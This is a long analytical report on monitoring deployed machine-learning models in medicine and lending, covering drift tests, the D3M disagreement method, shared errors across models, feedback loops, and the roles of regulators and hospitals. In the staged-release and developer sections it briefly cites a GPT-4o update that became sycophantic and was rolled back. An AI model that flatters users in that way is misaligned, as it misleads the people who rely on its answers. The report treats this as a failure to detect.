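Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that a team can check after every case without accumulating false alarms. The team first calculates an upper limit U for the model's error on the training source, using the held-out test, and chooses a tolerance ε for how much worse the model may be in use. As true outcomes arrive, it keeps updating a lower limit L for the error in use. It raises an alarm when

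L > U + ε.

The lower limit comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with high probability, however long the series continues. If the model's error stays within the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is below a level the team sets in advance, such as 5%.

The test compares the model's live error with its held-out error, so it can detect a model that was poor from the start. But the alarm threshold can be well above the held-out error. Suppose the held-out error is 10% on 1,000 cases. In one of the paper's simulations, uncertainty from a held-out set of that size added about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five more points, the alarm goes off only when the team can be confident that the live error exceeds 17.5%. A model with a live error of 16% would probably never trigger it, even after a million patients. A larger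 held-out set or a smaller tolerance would lower the threshold.

When conditions change over time, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a later rise in error. If a model has a 10% error on its first 1,000 patients and 30% afterwards, the running average passes 17.5% only after 600 more patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each time point and acting on the first alarm. This detects later changes faster, but false alarms become likely again over a long enough period.

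One experiment used a network trained on MNIST digits and a tolerance of ten points. The network was then given digits that had been blurred, crossed with a zigzag line or moved within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently set off the alarm. To a person, this is arguably the least harmful of the three changes, so someone inspecting the images would probably have worried about the others.

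### Releasing in stages

A staged release sends a small share of live cases to the new model and the rest to the old one. If the new model's results are worse, the team returns all cases to the old model, which is called a *rollback*. When the system assigns cases at random, both models handle cases from the same season and the same mix of users, so comparing their results shows the difference between the models more reliably than comparing the new model's results with the old model's from last month.

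A staged release works best for signs that appear quickly, such as crashes, unusual approval rates or complaints. Suppose a lender scores 100,000 applications a month and sends 5% of them to a new model. The lender will know within weeks if the new model refuses far more young applicants, but it may wait a year to learn which borrowers default. The sign also has to measure the right thing. When OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small share of users, the results looked good because users seemed to like the answers.

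Comparing the new model with the old one also reveals little if both are poor. At a first release there is no earlier model, so the site can roll back only to whatever people did before, and only if it has kept that process working.

In the opinion piece *Your ML model passed every test*, Pandey (2026), a practitioner, advises teams to rehearse the rollback. He describes teams discovering during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and three approvals. Restoring the old model doesn't undo decisions already made, so a lender would also need a record of the applicants the new model refused.

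### Checking for changed inputs

Because outcomes arrive late, many teams monitor the inputs instead. They record how often each value occurred in the training data and compare that with recent cases. Banks commonly use the *population stability index*, which divides a feature into bands and adds up

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of training cases in band i and qᵢ the share of recent ones. Solozobov notes that an index above 0.2 typically counts as a significant shift, though this threshold has no theoretical basis.

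At the clinic where Model B failed, the small group's share rose from 2% to 50%. The index for that feature is 0.48 × ln(25) + 0.48 × ln(1.96), or about 1.87, so a team would have a clear warning on the first day. But the calculation uses only the patients' data, so the team would get the same warning if it had released Model A, which works equally well for every group. At the original hospital, where Model B also fails the small group, the index is zero.

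Input checks are therefore best used as a signal to test the model again. They also find broken equipment and missing data quickly and with little effort. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, confirms that such methods don't need outcomes but may flag shifts that don't harm performance.

Harm can also occur with no change in the inputs. Solozobov points out that fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping their transactions looking ordinary. He tested a combination of label-free signals on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial changes and withholding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every change that affected the inputs, but it never detected a change in how likely the same kinds of transaction were to be fraudulent. No method that uses only inputs could have detected that kind of change.

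### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A team can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 answers a 90% chance of being right, about 900 should be right. The open-source company NannyML offers such a method. But the estimate is reliable only if the model stays calibrated, and calibration can fail when conditions change, as D'Amour's eye experiment showed with a new camera. If Model B reports 90% confidence for the group in which it is right half the time, the estimated accuracy for that group will still be 90%. Solozobov warns that such estimates are typically too high when a team most needs them to be accurate.

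Other methods compare several models. Baek and colleagues used agreement between networks to estimate accuracy at a new site. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a group of models to judge how far to trust each result from a commercial-style brain-bleed detector. Their method doesn't need access to the detector's internals, so a hospital could use it on a product it can't inspect. They tested it on 2,919 scans.

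### How D3M works

The method most closely related to underspecification is Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It looks for other models that fit the training data about as well as the released one but give different answers on new patients. If such models exist, the training data doesn't determine the right answers for those patients, so the released model's good test score is no longer reassuring.

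Models A and B show why this could work. In the small group, A is wrong 10% of the time and B 50%, so they must disagree about at least 40% of the group. That is at least 0.8% of all patients at the original hospital and at least 20% at the clinic, where the group makes up half the patients. A computer can count these disagreements without data on any patient's true outcome.

Training many complete networks would be expensive, so D3M varies only the last layer of one network. It has three stages.

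1. **Train.** The developer trains the network with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over possible scores, instead of one fixed set. The released model's answer for each patient is the one with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of held-out cases and 5,000 sets of alternative answers from the distribution. For each set, the program calculates how often it disagrees with the released model, and it records the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which gives the normal range of the highest disagreement rate.
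3. **Deploy.** At the hospital, the program carries out the same calculation on a batch of new patients. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal range.

D3M takes its normal range from held-out data rather than from last month's patients, so it can raise an alarm on the first batch at a new site. The hospital also doesn't need a copy of the training data, which may be confidential. Detectron, an earlier method, needs that data because it trains a second model at the site. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes how this second model learns to disagree with the deployed one as much as possible on the new cases.

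### What D3M guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised, two-class version of D3M that can search every model whose error on the training source is no higher than the released model's. They assume that only the mix of patients changes and that the relationship between patients' characteristics and outcomes stays the same. A new disease strain or a new treatment that improves survival could break this assumption.

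If none of those models disagrees with the released one more often at the new site than on the training source, the chance of a false alarm is at most slightly above the level the team chose, and this excess shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

To detect a harmful shift, D3M needs a number of new cases roughly proportional to

1 / (ξ − 2ε)²,

where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between the released model and any model in the set. Suppose the released model has a 5% error. If disagreement rises by 30 percentage points, the bracket is 0.2. If it rises by 20 points, the bracket is 0.1 and detection takes four times as many cases. An accurate model is therefore easier to monitor.

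D3M can also fail no matter how many cases it has. If the models in the set already disagree as much on the training source as they do at the new site, the chance of detecting a harmful shift falls to about the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model to make this less likely.

An alarm doesn't prove that the released model has got worse. The paper offers a proof that the model has got worse if disagreement rises by more than twice the size of the shift (the largest change in the probability of any set of cases). But this can't happen, because a shift can't change the disagreement between two fixed models by more than its own size. At the clinic in the example, an idealised D3M could raise an alarm whether the hospital had released Model A or Model B. The alarm would be correct that the choice between them now matters, but the hospital would still need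 some true outcomes to find out which one it had.

The working version of D3M is also weaker than the idealised one. It varies only the last layer, which made little difference in Teney's experiments, so it may miss many of the models that would disagree most. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their samples mostly agree with the released model. They compensate by adding randomness to the sampled answers, so part of the disagreement reflects the model's uncertainty about each patient.

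### D3M's results in hospitals and elsewhere

D3M needed a reasonably large batch to be reliable on three public datasets where accuracy is known to fall. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected.

| Dataset | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
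| Camelyon17 tissue images, new hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, which a hospital couldn't do before a shift had happened. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. Even among these runs, results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart data with 50 cases, so the monitor itself seems to depend heavily on the random seed.

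The largest test used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features, including test results from the first 48 hours after admission. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on patients from before 2018 and ran D3M in batches of 200 on data from each half-year through 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, even though the period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods.

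They then created a harmful shift by training a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and testing it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. About 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

The results over time are the more useful evidence, because a monitor that avoids false alarms can save staff a lot of work. The age test was easy enough that every method detected the shift, including some that check only for changed inputs, and few hospitals would use a model trained on young adults for patients over 85. The researchers divided the patients by date and by age, not by hospital, so the study doesn't show whether D3M would detect a model that works at six hospitals and fails at the seventh.

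A hospital would also have to decide how often to run it. With a 10% false-alarm rate and one batch a month, the hospital should expect about one false alarm a year, or about six if it monitored five patient groups separately. Disagreement also may not suit every type of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) argues that it is an unreliable signal for decision trees that learn continuously from a stream of data, because the trees don't adapt flexibly enough.

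### Errors that models share

Disagreement between models can reveal underspecification, but no method based on it can detect an error when all the models give the same wrong answer. Such shared errors are expected in a structural failure, such as the one caused by surgical ink, because the failure is common to every run of the pipeline.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how large this blind spot can be. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on cases of one kind, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of those cases that both get wrong is

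p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each miss 20% of patients with a disease. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 4% of patients, so comparing the models exposes 80% of the first model's misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 8.8%, and the comparison exposes only 56%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, on true and false claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdict from its text output and from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. On average, two models both labelled 13.3% of the false claims true in their text output, while two probes both labelled 9.1% true. The figure was lower for probes because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about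 two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

Choosing models from different developers helped little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. A hospital that buys a second product from a rival company may therefore get less added protection than it expects.

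Some shared errors are detectable without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could certify at most 11% as false. It detects nothing when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can certify more shared errors from unlabelled answers without assumptions about which claims are true.

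The formula applies to any two models, but these correlations come from language models judging written claims, and two medical classifiers could share more or fewer errors. D3M seems likely to do worse than a pair of separately built models, because all its alternatives use the same features from the same network. A hospital could measure how often the models share errors by having experts label a sample of cases on which the models agree, since reviewing only the disagreements would miss these errors.

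### Complaints and incident reports

Users sometimes notice failures that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI staff recognised the problem with GPT-4o within days, partly from users' reactions. Banks also learn which card charges were fraudulent mainly from complaints, since a customer who reports a charge alerts the bank to a fraud its model missed.

Relying on people to report errors works when the person affected can recognise the error. A customer can see a strange charge on a statement, but a refused borrower doesn't know that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Doctors may not be able to tell a patient whose sepsis the model missed from any other patient who got worse. If a model misses two extra patients a month at a hospital with twenty doctors, each doctor will see one about every ten months and is unlikely to notice a pattern.

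User reports don't provide an error rate, because they leave out the errors that people don't report. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model works, and an increase may mean a worse model, more users or a new complaints button. A site can learn more by recording the model's version, the input and the output with each report, then checking a random sample of similar cases.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

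Once staff act on a model's predictions, even complete and timely outcome data can be misleading. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can offer high-risk patients a follow-up appointment, which may prevent their return.

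Suppose the model flags 100 patients, correctly giving each a 40% risk, and all of them receive follow-up that halves it. About 20 return, so the model seems to have overstated the risk twofold. About 20 would also return if a poor model gave a 40% risk to 100 patients whose real risk was 20%, and follow-up did nothing. The outcomes alone therefore can't show whether the model was wrong or the follow-up worked.

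The bias can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt the treatment that later gets the patient counted as a sepsis case.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that an obvious remedy, judging the model only on untreated patients, can raise the rate of false alarms because these patients mostly have a low predicted risk. The paper also simulates how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has become worse.

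Feng and colleagues correct for this by weighting the patients. Suppose the hospital flags 100 patients and randomly assigns 80 of them to follow-up. Each of the other 20 then counts as five patients, so if 8 of them return, the estimate is 40 returns per 100 flagged patients without follow-up. This matches the true risk, but with only 20 patients the 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 60%.

Withholding follow-up from high-risk patients is hard to justify if doctors already know that it works. The hospital can instead use its records to estimate how likely each patient was to be treated, then weight patients' outcomes using those estimates. This requires that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and that some patients of every kind went untreated. The more accurate the model, the more likely doctors are to treat everyone it flags, leaving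 no untreated patients to compare them with.

Feng and colleagues compared three standards, each with randomised and with ordinary data:

- The overall share of correct predictions must stay above a minimum.
- The share must stay above a minimum in each of several chosen groups.
- The predicted risks must not be too extreme for any group, compared with the real rate of readmission.

They simulated a sudden change in patients' risk under twelve sets of conditions. An uncorrected monitor was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other conditions. Of the corrected monitors, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting the change. They worked about as well with ordinary data as with randomised data, so a hospital might not need to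 randomise treatment.

The check for extreme predictions can also raise an alarm when nothing has changed, if the model was badly calibrated from the start. Feng and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such an alarm, because it may not mean that performance has declined. But the alarm is useful to a hospital that may have received a poor model, because it can reveal a fault that was there on the first day.

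Feedback can also affect the next model. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites evidence that a model raises more false alarms after developers retrain it on data produced while people relied on it too heavily. The held-out test for the new model would come from the same data, so a good score might partly reflect the old model's influence. Recording which prediction staff saw and what they did about it at least gives a team the information to correct for this later.

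## Who is placed to notice and withdraw a poor model

A monitoring alarm protects people only if someone then withdraws the model. At a 2025 workshop on monitoring, one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The developer, the organisation using the model, the regulator and the people affected are all plausible answers. But they see different parts of a failure, and those who notice it first often can't withdraw the model.

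### What practitioners told NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran that workshop and two others. One of the three had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants from research and industry. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' remarks with a review of 87 papers.

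NIST staff drafted categories of monitoring from an initial 23 papers, partly with suggestions from three language models. They revised the draft after participants had criticised it, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into six final categories:

- Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across the computers that run it.
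- Human factors monitoring checks whether the output is good and whether people can understand the system.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring looks at wider effects, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

A poor model would show up mainly in functionality monitoring. But this monitoring checks whether a model *continues* to work well, and a poor model may never have worked well. Some participants saw this problem and asked whether anyone had established baselines. Another asked how to judge a model's competence when several alternatives are possible, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of tools for comparing models as a gap. This is close to the problem of underspecification, though they don't discuss differences between training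 runs.

Participants named mostly practical obstacles. They lacked trusted standards for what to measure, and they often couldn't see how a supplier had built its model or what other companies did with their data. Suppliers changed their products faster than staff could check them. Monitoring was expensive, qualified people were hard to hire, and companies had little incentive to report incidents. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

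These are the views of people who chose to attend, and 84 of the 157 at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. The study is therefore useful for identifying obstacles, but it can't show how common each one is. It also focuses on generative AI, so some obstacles may matter less for a hospital's risk score.

### The developer

Before release, only the developer can compare a model with others from the same pipeline. After release, what the developer can see depends on where the model runs. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so its staff noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days and could restore the old version for everyone. Epic's sepsis model ran inside hospitals, which held the patients' outcomes, and its faults took years to attract wide attention.

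A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over the model, because anyone can keep a copy. One participant at the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can release a better version and warn users about the old one, but it can't make them switch.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to look hard for problems in their models. Participants told NIST that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors in medical start-ups reward regulatory clearance far more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help patients. Publishing how much results vary between training runs could also put a company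 at a disadvantage, because a rival that trained only one model would have no variation to report.

### The organisation using the model

A hospital can see what happened to its patients, and it can stop using a product without anyone's permission. At least one large hospital switched off Epic's model during the pandemic. But a hospital usually can't retrain a supplier's model or find out whether another training run would have produced a better one. Unless it has kept an older version or a second product, it has to go back to working without a model.

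It may not be clear within a hospital who can withdraw a model. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates medical devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he urged health systems to settle, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes three decisions: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A doctor can override the model alone, but a poor model is more likely to need suspending across a unit, because its errors may become visible only across many patients.

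Regulators still rely heavily on doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review a model's output before acting on it. BMJ (2026) criticises this approach for expecting doctors who are already short of time to supervise an opaque algorithm as well. Schabacker similarly argues that a hospital can require a doctor to look at each X-ray, but won't know how often the doctor catches a serious error unless it checks.

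Some evidence suggests that doctors' involvement drops off after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, because some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't describe. The sample is also small, and researchers who write about building a model may finish writing before it has been in use for long.

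Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the wider problem an "accountability vacuum". The law may well apply to a failed model, but nobody has clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring and correcting it. Agyei's examples include Epic's sepsis model and the eye-screening system in Thailand. Agyei proposes assigning each duty across a system's whole life, including investigating incidents and telling patients about them.

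Hospitals could also control which tools they buy. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest institutional formularies, modelled on lists of approved drugs, through which hospitals would test tools against local standards and track them afterwards. The medical reference service epocrates considers health systems the realistic point of control in the near term, which seems right for large hospitals. The committee that approves a tool could decide in advance what result would lead to its withdrawal, so that staff wouldn't have to argue about the threshold during an incident.

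### The American regulator

The FDA can refuse to authorise a medical device or act against one already on sale, and its decisions apply to every US hospital. But it has limited information about how devices perform in use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that more than 1,600 authorised AI devices are now available, but regulators have no central way to track them after release.

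Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have taken the same route, so weak evidence can carry over from one generation to the next. The comparison also does little to detect underspecification, because a poor model and a good one from the same pipeline have practically the same scores and could both look equivalent to the older product.

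Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched the FDA's summaries for links to registered trials, then searched for results and publications.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
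| Tested on outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the method misses validation that manufacturers never disclosed, as epocrates notes. For example, a company may have run a trial that its FDA summary didn't mention. The review's own breakdown classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

A hospital could discover a poor model by measuring its accuracy on local patients, without waiting to see whether fewer of them died. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, which could be enough to do this. The lack of detail is more worrying than the figure of three devices, which has attracted the most attention. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and only three of those covered race or ethnicity. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

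### Recalls and incident reports

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns about many problems from recalls and reports of harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 AI devices in which 6%, or about 57, had been recalled. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Such early recalls are consistent with faults present from the start, as in a poor model, but equally consistent with ordinary software bugs, and the study's count doesn't separate recalls by cause.

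A low recall rate is only weak evidence that the other 94% work well. People report events that look like malfunctions, such as a frozen screen or a result filed under the wrong patient. They are much less likely to report a few extra missed cases, which no single doctor may notice.

ECRI has run a free, confidential service for reporting device problems since 1972, and in 2026 it tried to bring in more reports by adding a route for AI errors and near misses (ECRI, 2026). Its staff investigate each report and can issue warnings to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety or compliance. About 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

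The survey is small and measures beliefs, so the 9% is not a rate of harm. The 35% may be more useful. If more than a third of the people responsible for safety can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, a reporting system will miss many of those errors.

Warnings can also be slow. The FDA has been running a pilot programme to shorten the delay between learning of a potentially serious problem and telling the public, according to ECRI's *FDA expanded its Early Alert pilot communication program for medical devices*. ECRI, which is promoting its own alert service, claims that its alerts often go out weeks or months before FDA recalls.

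### A surveillance system for hospitals

In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. ECRI's *AI resources* lists ECRI's reply and its response to HTI-5, a separate federal proposal to remove more than half of a set of certification criteria, including requirements on software that supports clinical decisions. The federal government has therefore been considering more scrutiny of AI devices and fewer requirements for some related software at about the same time.

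ECRI announced on December 3, 2026, that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor AI devices in real use. Yesil describes the plan as a national surveillance system. A group of US hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data, and ECRI will publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluations. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the year of data begins after that, full results are unlikely before the spring of 2028.

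A year of data would reveal large failures at most hospitals, but smaller ones only at busy hospitals. If a model detected 80% of cases in validation, a hospital with 20 confirmed cases a month could use the same test as before to notice a fall to about 73%, while a hospital with five could notice only a fall to about 66% or lower.

The dashboards could be most useful for comparing versions of a product. Chance in training can't explain differences between hospitals that run the same weights, as they did with Epic's original model. But if a routine update was followed by worse results at most hospitals in the same month, the new version would be the likely cause. This would work only if each hospital recorded which version made each prediction.

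The contract doesn't give ECRI the power to withdraw a device, so the FDA or the hospitals would still have to act. More rules may follow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 the agency also asked for views on devices that use generative AI (Edwards, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*).

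Yesil reports that draft UK guidance from 2026 would restrict five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period in the National Health Service instead of full adoption. If the evidence is still unclear when that period ends, someone would have to make a case for keeping the tools, rather than for withdrawing them as under full adoption.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the developer, which it calls the provider, the main duty to monitor a high-risk system. Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The organisation using the system, the deployer, must monitor it too. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. If the provider learns that its system breaks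 the Act's requirements, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 if someone has died. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This rule would help anyone who wanted to run the retraining test, since companies otherwise have little reason to preserve a failed model. For medical devices, which already have their own incident rules, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

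The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the provider becomes aware of it, so they don't speed up the slow part, which is discovering that a model misses too many patients. For a medical system, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes collecting error rates, results for subgroups and how often doctors override the algorithm. It recommends that purchase contracts state which of these the provider will monitor and which the hospital will. Without such a contract, a provider might have a monitoring plan but no data on outcomes.

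The high-risk duties have been postponed. According to *The National Law Review*, they will start on December 2, 2027, for systems in listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, medical devices remain under the existing device rules.

### Banks and their supervisors

Banks have had guidance of this kind for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them independently of the people who built them, and keep checking them once in use by comparing predictions with outcomes.

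The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand a model and can get it changed. According to the guidance, they need competence, an incentive to find faults and enough standing in the bank for managers to listen. A hospital specialist who notices a problem but has to persuade three committees lacks that standing.

Bank supervisors have more access than most regulators. They examine banks regularly, can read the validation files and can press a bank to fix or stop using a model. But like the bank, they have to wait for loans to default to see how well the model predicted them.

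### Whether any rule asks for a second training run

These rules could address underspecification directly by requiring the developer to train the model more than once, to report how much the results varied, or to keep some of the alternative models so that a user could later compare them with the released one. None of the three regimes expressly requires the first two, though parts of the European and banking rules come close to requiring the third.

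| Rules | Several training runs | Report of the spread | Alternatives kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's 510(k) route | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not required | Not required | Backup plans suggested as one route to robustness |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Not required | Not required | Comparison with other models encouraged |

The bank guidance came closest because it encouraged benchmarking, in which a bank compares its model's outputs with those of an alternative and investigates large differences. Benchmarking could reveal a poor model. But if the alternative comes from an entirely different pipeline, such as the one behind a credit bureau's score, a difference doesn't show how much the bank's own model depended on chance.

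The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. An authority could argue that a developer can't demonstrate robustness with one training run, though the Act doesn't require it to take that view. The Act would give authorities access to a provider's documentation, its training and test data, and in some circumstances its source code. After a failure, an authority could therefore in principle rerun the training pipeline with twenty different random seeds, which hospitals investigating Epic's model could never do. It would need computing power and staff, and both could be scarce.

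The rules also treat each update as a separate event to approve or document, although every retraining draws a new model from the same set of possible models. Since 2024, FDA guidance has let makers get planned changes, including retraining, approved in advance if they describe how they will test each new version. Those tests would catch some poor updates if they included stress tests, but if they checked only average accuracy, a maker could install a poor model that the regulator had approved in advance.

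### The people affected

A patient or borrower can sometimes spot an individual error before anyone else, but rarely sees enough to recognise a faulty model. US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, but don't have to say whether an equally accurate model would have approved them. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of a system's role in certain decisions and allow them to complain to the authority that supervises the system.

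A pattern of complaints might persuade an authority to investigate a model, though a single complaint can't compel a company to withdraw it. Collecting enough complaints to show a pattern is hard. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that people won't report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or if they don't know they can. A patient whose cancer a model missed may not know that a model read the scan. Agyei proposes that hospitals plan how to inform and compensate patients, which would help because a hospital must find out which patients an error affected before it can tell them.

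### Cost, privacy and small hospitals

The usual objection to stricter monitoring is its cost. Participants told NIST that some organisations avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and one participant complained that a field study could wait months for approval even when it was exempt from the rules on human subjects. Expert labels are often a large part of the expense. If a radiologist takes three minutes per scan, reading the 1,090 scans needed to find 109 bleeds takes about 55 hours.

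Those 55 hours are a reason to keep alternative models, because once an expert has labelled the scans, the hospital can use the same labels to score any number of models. Comparing the released model with four alternatives takes little more work than testing it alone. Training the alternatives also takes little computing for a model such as a sepsis score built from decision trees. This argument does not apply to a large language model, where another pretraining run could cost as much as the first. A rule requiring several training runs of every model would make no sense, but one limited to small medical and credit models might cost very little.

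Privacy is a harder problem. Records of a model's use can contain personal data that a hospital or company can't legally share without consent. Hospitals can share counts instead, such as the number of patients with a disease in each group and the number the model missed. But even a count can identify somebody in a very small group, and an average is most likely to hide a failure in the small groups. Suppose a hospital won't publish any figure based on fewer than ten patients, and a group has two confirmed cases a month. The hospital couldn't publish monthly figures for that group, but it could publish a yearly total. This would protect the patients' privacy, but a failure would take longer to find.

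Small hospitals may have too few cases and staff to notice a poor model. Schabacker advises buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those places have similar patients, staff and routines. This is sensible, but another hospital's results can mislead, as the updated sepsis model's very different alert thresholds showed. ECRI's system might help by pooling data, but the hospitals that volunteer for it will probably be those with spare staff. If so, its dashboards would have little data from the hospitals that need them most.

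Academic medical centres that develop and use their own models are unusually well placed to deal with underspecification, because they have the pipeline, the patients and the outcomes in one institution. A small hospital that borrowed one of their models would not have the pipeline. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for the models these centres build for themselves, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

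Researchers also haven't settled when a monitor should trigger action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns buyers that market authorisation is not enough evidence that a tool is safe in their setting. It also calls for research on which measurements should trigger a response and how to check subgroups when outcomes are late or scarce. A regulator that tested all 1,600 devices every month at the 5% level would get about 80 false alarms a month even if every device worked perfectly.

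Acting on a false alarm can hurt patients as well. The eye-screening system tested in Thailand found more of the cases that needed a referral than human graders did, so switching it off without good reason could have left more people undiagnosed. This is a reason to respond in stages, with one hospital suspending a model while others check their own results before anyone recalls it everywhere. Suspension is also easier when a hospital has a replacement, especially one it has been running silently on the same patients, because it already knows how well that model works there.
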